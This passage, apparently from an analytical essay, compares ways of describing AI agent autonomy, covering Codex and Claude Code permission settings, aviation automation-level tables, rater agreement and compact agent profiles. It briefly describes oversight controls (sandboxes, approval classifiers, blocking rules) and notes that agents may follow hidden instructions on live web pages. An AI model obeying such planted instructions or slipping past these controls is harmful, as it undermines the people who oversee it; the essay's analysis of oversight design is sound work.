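The lower levels separate advice from physical action, and the upper ones reduce supervision. This order works if laboratories automate suggestions before equipment, but a robot can also follow a chemist's procedure without suggesting anything. Kumar and colleagues describe robotic platforms that carried out programmed syntheses before current language-model agents existed. Levels 1 and 2 do not fit such a robot because they involve no physical action, and level 3 does not fit because it requires a machine-generated procedure.

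ExxonMobil's scale has a similar problem at its lower levels. An agent at A1 can carry out a small task when someone calls it, while one at A2 may only advise. Moving up from A1 to A2 can therefore reduce what the machine does at the last stage.

Another ladder, in ARC's section on coding assistants, runs from suggesting code to editing files with approval, to running long workflows that may skip approvals, to accessing live systems. The last step expands what the agent can access without making it more independent, so an agent that must ask before every command on a live system would still be in the top category.

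### What the settings of coding agents control

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex as of June 2026, describes two main controls. The operating system enforces a sandbox that limits what the agent's commands can reach, and an approval policy determines when the agent must ask for permission.

It is hard to judge an agent's freedom from its approval policy alone. Under the policy "never", Codex doesn't stop to ask for permission. In a read-only sandbox, it can read files but not change anything. If the sandbox lets it write in the project folder, it can edit files there and run commands. With no sandbox, it can act almost anywhere the user's computer allows. On the 0 to 4 scale, action implementation could be at 0 in the read-only case and at 3 in the other two, provided the agent reports what it has done.

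Codex has separate settings for web search and for internet access by the commands it runs. Commands have no internet access by default, but the agent can search a stored index of web pages that OpenAI maintains. The user can switch to live search or turn search off. The user can therefore let the agent gather information from the web without letting its commands send data to outside services. The stored index reduces the risk that the agent will follow hidden instructions on a live page, although OpenAI warns users not to trust the results.

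Another setting determines who answers approval requests. The user answers them by default but can delegate eligible requests to a reviewer agent. The reviewer checks only actions that already need approval, and it refuses those with critical risk. Changing the reviewer does not change the sandbox, so what the agent can access and how much the human is involved can vary separately.

Claude Code combines more of these choices in its permission modes. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, as of November 2026, lists six:

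| Mode | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Manual | Asks before most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Edits files and runs common file commands in the project folder without asking |
| Plan | Explores and writes a plan, and normally cannot edit the project's files until the user approves it |
| Auto | Acts without routine requests, while a classifier reviews actions |
| Don't ask | Refuses any action that would otherwise need a request |
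| Bypass permissions | Skips nearly all requests |

Interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan, if users have a recent version. Besides changing how actions are approved, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. A user who chooses it to avoid approving routine commands may also lose some chances to correct the agent's choices.

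These modes can't be ranked on a single scale. "Don't ask" never interrupts the user, but it may allow fewer actions than Manual. In Plan mode, by default, if auto mode is available, a classifier reviews most shell commands so the user doesn't have to approve them. In Manual mode, the agent must ask the user about most commands but can edit files once she agrees. Plan mode then gives the agent more freedom to run commands and less freedom to edit than Manual mode does.

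Users can set rules that allow an individual tool's actions, block them or require the agent to ask first. A rule that blocks a web tool limits information acquisition, and one that blocks a command for releasing software limits action implementation. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents checks blocking rules before it applies the mode, so these rules hold even in bypass mode.

Anthropic points out that the software enforces these rules whatever the model tries to do, while a written instruction such as "never edit the tests" only influences what the agent attempts.

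The table matches the main settings to the four stages.

| Setting | Stage or dimension it mainly governs |
|---|---|
| Codex sandbox | What the agent can reach, especially at action implementation |
| Codex approval policy | When action implementation needs permission |
| Codex web search | Sources for information acquisition |
| Codex network access | Sources for acquisition, and outside effects of actions |
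| Codex reviewer | Who gives permission |
| Claude Code plan mode | Approval of the plan, at decision selection, before edits |
| Claude Code's other modes | Mostly permission for actions, though auto mode also affects when the agent asks about its choices |
| Claude Code tool rules | Acquisition or action, depending on the tool |

None of them sets a level for information analysis. These settings let a user restrict the files an agent reads and the commands it runs, but they don't let her require approval of its interpretation before it makes a choice. Plan mode comes closest, because a written plan may include the diagnosis it is based on.

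### Dimensions by proposal

Most of the proposals treat autonomy as one quantity and add properties such as reach, capability or risk, while the human-factors model divides autonomy by stage. A profile could combine the two approaches by giving each stage a level and also stating which systems the agent can reach and whether people can undo its actions. The coding agents already do part of this, with separate controls for gathering information, approving plans and taking action.

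| Proposal | How it treats autonomy | Other dimensions | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | A level for each of four stages | None in the profile | Designing automation |
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | One level, by the user's role | Agency, without levels | Designing and certifying agents |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | One level | Efficacy, goal complexity, generality | Regulation |
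| Safin and Balta | One level, which can vary by workflow step | Agency, including reversibility | Design for regulated work |
| Zheng and colleagues | One permitted level | Capability | Approving agents in a company |
| Cihon and colleagues | Derived from impact and oversight | None | Assessing agents from their code |
| *Defining AI Agents* | One of five dimensions | Environment, learning, goals, coherence | Comparing research |
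| ARC | One level and one of 12 risk ratings | Authority, reach, reversibility, data and others | Choosing safeguards |
| Kumar and colleagues | One ladder from advice to independent research | None | Classifying laboratories |
| Codex settings | When the agent asks, and who answers | File, network and web access | Controlling an agent in use |
| Claude Code settings | Modes that combine planning and approval | Rules for each tool, and a separate sandbox | Controlling an agent in use |

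## How much detail can readers use?

A profile that gave each stage a level and listed what an agent can reach and undo would be longer than any single scale. Whether it would be too long depends on its readers. Engineers in aviation and spaceflight have worked with detailed tables of levels for more than 20 years, and their experience shows the benefits and drawbacks of that detail.

### Tables for engineers

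The 2000 paper is still best known for its ten-point scale. It gave a full scale only for decision selection, so later teams wrote their own. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, 2003) describes a table that NASA engineers made for a prototype spacecraft flight management system. *Not all or nothing, not all the same* (Save, 2014) explains a taxonomy for European air traffic management that Save and Feuerberg had published in 2012. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* (Ruscio, Metge and colleagues, 2024) presents a later, general version from a human-factors team at Airbus.

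| Table | Levels of acquisition | Levels of analysis | Levels of decision | Levels of action | Definitions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| European taxonomy | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 28 |
| GALA | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

A rating is much shorter than the table behind it, because it uses at most one definition from each column. But a reader who sees "C4, D6" has to look both codes up. In the European taxonomy, a 4 stands for low-level automatic decision making in one column and high-level support for actions in the next. GALA reduces the need for lookups by giving each level the same general meaning at every stage, so a reader can learn six meanings instead of 24. Level 3, for example, always means that the machine works under the operator's supervision.

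Stage-by-stage detail can correct a false impression. Airliners carry a system called TCAS that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Pilots normally disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves, but Airbus developed a mode in which the autopilot flies it. Some people took this to mean that the pilot was "no longer in the loop". Save rates decision selection at C4 with or without the new mode. Only action implementation changes, from D2 to D6 on a scale that goes up to D8. At D6, the crew still has to monitor the manoeuvre and can take over.

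Small differences within one stage can matter too. An arrival manager works out the order in which aircraft should land. One version showed controllers roughly how much time each aircraft had to gain or lose, and another gave an exact speed and a time to begin the descent. Save reports that controllers preferred the vaguer advice, because terrain and local airspace often ruled out the exact instructions. The vaguer advice let them choose between slowing an aircraft down and bringing it down earlier. Controllers were free to ignore the advice in both versions, so both could be level 4 on the ten-point scale.

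Few functions need all four columns. Save's project analysed 26 automated functions. Those for controllers mostly automated the two information stages, while those on aircraft mostly automated action. A table for a whole control room may therefore have many rows but only one or two important entries in each row.

### Do raters agree?

A detailed profile is worth reading only if another competent person would fill it out in much the same way. Ruscio and colleagues explain why even experts have trouble with existing frameworks. Some distinctions, such as that between sensation and perception, require specialist knowledge, and some frameworks don't define their levels clearly enough for every case.

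GALA has the same problem. Ruscio and colleagues describe a typical arrival manager that gathers information by criteria the controller can change (rated A3), does all the analysis (B5), preselects advice for her to approve (C2) and leaves her to give the instructions to pilots (D0). But GALA describes level 5 as completely decoupled from the human, and in this example the controller sees the results of the analysis. If she can also see the criteria behind them, another rater might reasonably choose B4. Save treats the arrival manager as a decision function, so his classification and theirs cover different parts of the tool, and a reader would have to notice this before comparing them.

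NASA's team used a questionnaire to try to make ratings more consistent. The version for decision functions has 35 questions, including how well a person could understand the function and how much time there is to perform it. A "high" answer counts towards more autonomy on some questions, and a "low" answer does on others, which makes it harder for raters to steer towards the result they want.

The questionnaire originally produced one level. Proud and colleagues considered this a major flaw because that level reflected both how far people would trust a function and whether automating it was worth the cost. The revised version gives a separate level for each, and the designer uses the lower one. More testing or training might raise the level if trust is the limit, but would not help much if cost is. The team had not yet calibrated the results against the table, so a score of 5 did not reliably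 correspond to level 5.

Rating 20 functions at 35 questions each would require 700 answers, and Proud and colleagues acknowledged that rating many functions can be tiresome. They also expected raters' biases and backgrounds to affect the results, so they recommended averaging the ratings of several people. But an average can hide disagreement, as when one rater chooses 2, another chooses 6, and the result is 4.

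Raters are also less likely to agree on a whole profile as it gets longer. If two raters agreed on each entry 95% of the time, independently of the other entries, they would agree on all of a four-entry profile about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), but on all of a 24-entry profile only about 29% of the time (0.95²⁴). In practice the drop would probably be less steep, because raters who interpret one definition differently will tend to disagree wherever it applies and agree elsewhere.

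The best figures on how consistently people describe AI agents come from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 30 widely used agents under 45 headings each. At least one other annotator reviewed every entry, and the team had to resolve discrepancies in only 37 of the 1,350 fields, or just under 3%. But checking an answer is easier than producing the same one independently, and many of the headings cover plain facts, such as the developer's name. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that people would agree on levels of automation.

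### Why some airlines gave up on levels

A 2013 working-group report published by the FAA, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, found that several airlines had begun with a simple, rigid hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots. After some experience with it, they concluded that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots can combine the autopilot, autothrust (automatic control of engine power), the flight director (which shows them how to steer) and the flight management system in different ways.

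If pilots could switch these four features on and off independently, there would be 16 combinations. A ladder on which each step only adds features could include at most five. It would have to leave out either flying by hand with autothrust on or using the autopilot with autothrust off, because each combination has a feature the other lacks.

The airlines replaced their hierarchy with an instruction to use whatever combination suited the situation, rather than with a more detailed table. CAAS, Singapore's aviation regulator, reports that a similar rule was the most common in a review of 16 airline policies, but notes that it depends on the crew understanding the automation. In one of its examples, a pilot flying by hand makes control inputs that would normally be right, but autothrust is still on in a mode that does not suit the manoeuvre, so the aircraft ends up on the wrong path or at the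 wrong speed. A list of each feature's setting would help here only if the pilot also knew how the settings interact.

The same working group found fault with both very short and very detailed instructions. Some airlines told confused pilots to turn off all the automation. The group thought this could be too simple, since it may be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave autothrust on. But it found signs that pilots are less likely to follow procedures that are too prescriptive. Observers on ordinary flights often saw crews skip required cross-checks of the data they had entered, usually without consequences.

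Engineers who automate oil drilling have had a similar experience with levels. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2014 workshop at which Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the drilling company Schlumberger, reviewed two well-known scales that an industry group had been discussing for five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the room found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. One workshop is limited evidence, but the people there had a practical reason to want a good scale.

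Both cases are stronger evidence against a single hierarchy than against separate levels for each stage, which neither group seems to have tried. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that separate hierarchies only describe unique cases. If they are right, a profile will grow long because every task and circumstance will need its own row.

### Shortening a coding agent's profile

Suppose the agent that fixed the online shop's refund fault now fixes faults, updates libraries (code written by others that the shop relies on) and corrects customer records. It works either on the live shop or on a test copy with invented customers. Three types of task, two conditions and four stages make 24 entries, rated here on the 0 to 4 scale.

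| Task | Where | Acquisition | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a fault | Test copy | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fix a fault | Live shop | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Update a library | Test copy | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Update a library | Live shop | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct customer records | Test copy | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Correct customer records | Live shop | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The last row is the strictest. The agent has to ask before it reads real customers' records, and after someone approves its proposed correction, a staff member makes the change by hand.

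Analysis is at level 3 in every row, so one sentence can replace the column: "The agent always reports what it thinks is wrong." Without the column, the three rows for the test copy are identical, and so are the live rows for faults and libraries. Merging the identical rows leaves three.

| Work | Acquisition | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything on the test copy | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Faults and libraries on the live shop | 4 | 2 | 2 |
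| Customer records on the live shop | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Anyone could reconstruct all 24 entries from this table and the sentence about analysis. A shorter profile would have to leave something out. It could give only the ceilings for each place, which are 4, 3 and 3 on the test copy and 4, 2 and 2 on the live shop, or it could flag only where the agent makes decisions without approval.

| Version | Entries left | What a reader can no longer tell |
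|---|---|---|
| Full table | 24 | Nothing |
| Constant column replaced by a sentence | 18 | Nothing |
| Identical rows merged | 9 | Nothing |
| Ceilings for each place | 6 | That live customer records have stricter rules |
| Flag for decisions without approval | 2 | Whether the agent needs approval to read or change things, and what it reports |

The ceilings never understate the agent's freedom, so they are fairly safe to rely on, but they can overstate it a great deal. A ceiling of 4 for acquisition on the live shop means only that at least one of the three tasks is at level 4, which is true of 61 of the 125 possible combinations of levels (5³ − 4³). A shop owner who wanted to keep the agent away from her customers' data might reject it because of the 4, even though it already asks before accessing that data.

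Reducing the table to one level loses more detail. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) recommends rating each part of a dental AI system separately, then classifying the system by the highest level of execution that people have delegated to it. That rule would give the shop's agent a 3 because of its work on the test copy, but an agent that could change the live shop without asking would also get a 3.

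Words can be shorter than numbers if the reader doesn't know the scale. The following four sentences contain everything in the 24 entries:

> The agent reads files without listing them and always reports its diagnosis. On the test copy, it chooses and makes changes, then reports them. On the live shop, it needs approval for its choice and for each change. For live customer records, it also needs approval to read them, and staff make the changes.

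The profile became short because the agent's rules are regular. If the owner gave the agent ten more types of task under the same rules, the merged table would still have three rows. If each task had its own rules, no rows would merge, and Jamieson and Skraaning's worry about unique cases would be justified. A company that wants a readable profile may therefore have to simplify the agent's permissions as well as the description.

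The summary also becomes wrong more easily. If an update let the agent correct customer records on the live shop by itself, only one entry in the full table would change, but the last of the summary's four sentences would be false. Someone has to keep the full table and rewrite the summary whenever an entry changes.

### Designers, buyers and users

Designers have the most use for the full table because they may be deciding on a single entry, as Airbus was when it connected TCAS to the autopilot. People who plan for a whole industry can manage with much less detail. SESAR, the European air traffic management research programme that included Save's work, also has a short scale for public use in SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*. At levels 1 to 4, the controller is called an enhanced decision-maker, a director, a supervisor and a safeguarder, respectively. The plan is to reach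 level 2 by 2035 and, for certain phases of flight, level 4 by 2045.

One number per date works well as a target, but it omits the operating limits that a controller on duty would need to know. At level 4, the system runs by itself only within set limits, and when it risks leaving them, it suggests moving back to level 3 or lower.

#### What buyers can find out

Someone choosing between agents may have trouble finding the information. Staufer and colleagues used only public sources and what developers told them, and found nothing for 227 of their 1,350 fields. The blanks included 135 of the 240 fields on safety (56%), such as test results and known incidents, compared with about 8% of the other fields. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but they gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

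Length was a smaller problem. The completed fields averaged 14 words, which comes to roughly 500 words per agent, or about a page. A buyer could read that for two or three products, though probably not for all 30.

Blank fields are especially risky in a numeric profile because a reader may mistake one for a zero and conclude that a person does all the work. Staufer and colleagues avoid this confusion by distinguishing features that an agent definitely lacks, features they found no information about, and headings that do not apply.

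Their entries on autonomy also show how little a buyer can learn from a single scale. They use the five user roles that Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed, but most agents work at several levels, so the index gives ranges. As of the end of 2025, Claude Code ranged from level 1 to level 4, which rules out only one of the five levels. The entry on approval is more useful. It states that the agent asked before running commands, editing files or reading files outside the folder where it started, so one sentence covers both information acquisition and action implementation.

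Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze to build their own agents. The index lists it at levels 1 to 3 while someone designs an agent and at level 5 when the finished agent runs on automatic triggers. These two entries are much more useful than a single range from 1 to 5 because a buyer can see when the high level applies.

None of this proves that buyers would understand a profile better than a single level. Researchers could test this by giving one group of buyers the single level, another the nine-entry table and a third the four sentences, then asking all three the same practical questions, such as whether the agent could change a customer's address without asking. They should also measure how long buyers take to answer and how confident they are, because a table that buyers confidently misread could be worse than no table.

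#### What users need during a task

Someone already working with an agent has less time to read than a buyer and just wants to know what the agent will do next. FAA's *ACT ARC Recommendation 16-10*, a follow-up to the 2013 report, notes that airline policies had focused on the automated systems or their levels rather than on using automation as a tool to manage the flight path. Users of software agents may likewise care less about an agent's level than about whether it is about to send a message to their customers.

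Designers of the detailed tables have recognised that users need something different. In the abstract of *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, Ruscio and colleagues describe a planned separate, more compact version for operators whose share of the work changes while they are doing it.

In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) tried to make NASA's table easier to discuss by adding names and pictures. They also marked whether the person is in the loop, on the loop (watching, and able to step in) or out of it. They designed screens for supervising a fleet of uncrewed boats at level 4, which they call "task delegation", and level 6, "goal delegation". Two naval experts tried both and had no clear favourite. The team combined the two levels in a new design, which two more experts evaluated. Overall, the experts preferred different levels for different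 steps, depending on the situation.

This supports separate entries, but four people is a very small sample. The experts judged the screens, and nobody compared the new table with NASA's original, so the study does not show whether the names and pictures make the levels easier to understand.

The new labels also leave unclear what the system does when the operator doesn't respond. In van Tuijn and colleagues' general description of level 4, the machine goes ahead with its own proposal if the operator does not choose in time. Their combined design uses the same level for safety-critical actions that the system may carry out "only after human approval". If the operator is away, the boat acts under the first rule, like level 6 of the ten-point scale, and waits under the second, like level 5. The sentence "on the live shop, it needs approval" is unclear in the same way unless it also includes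 what happens when the user doesn't answer.
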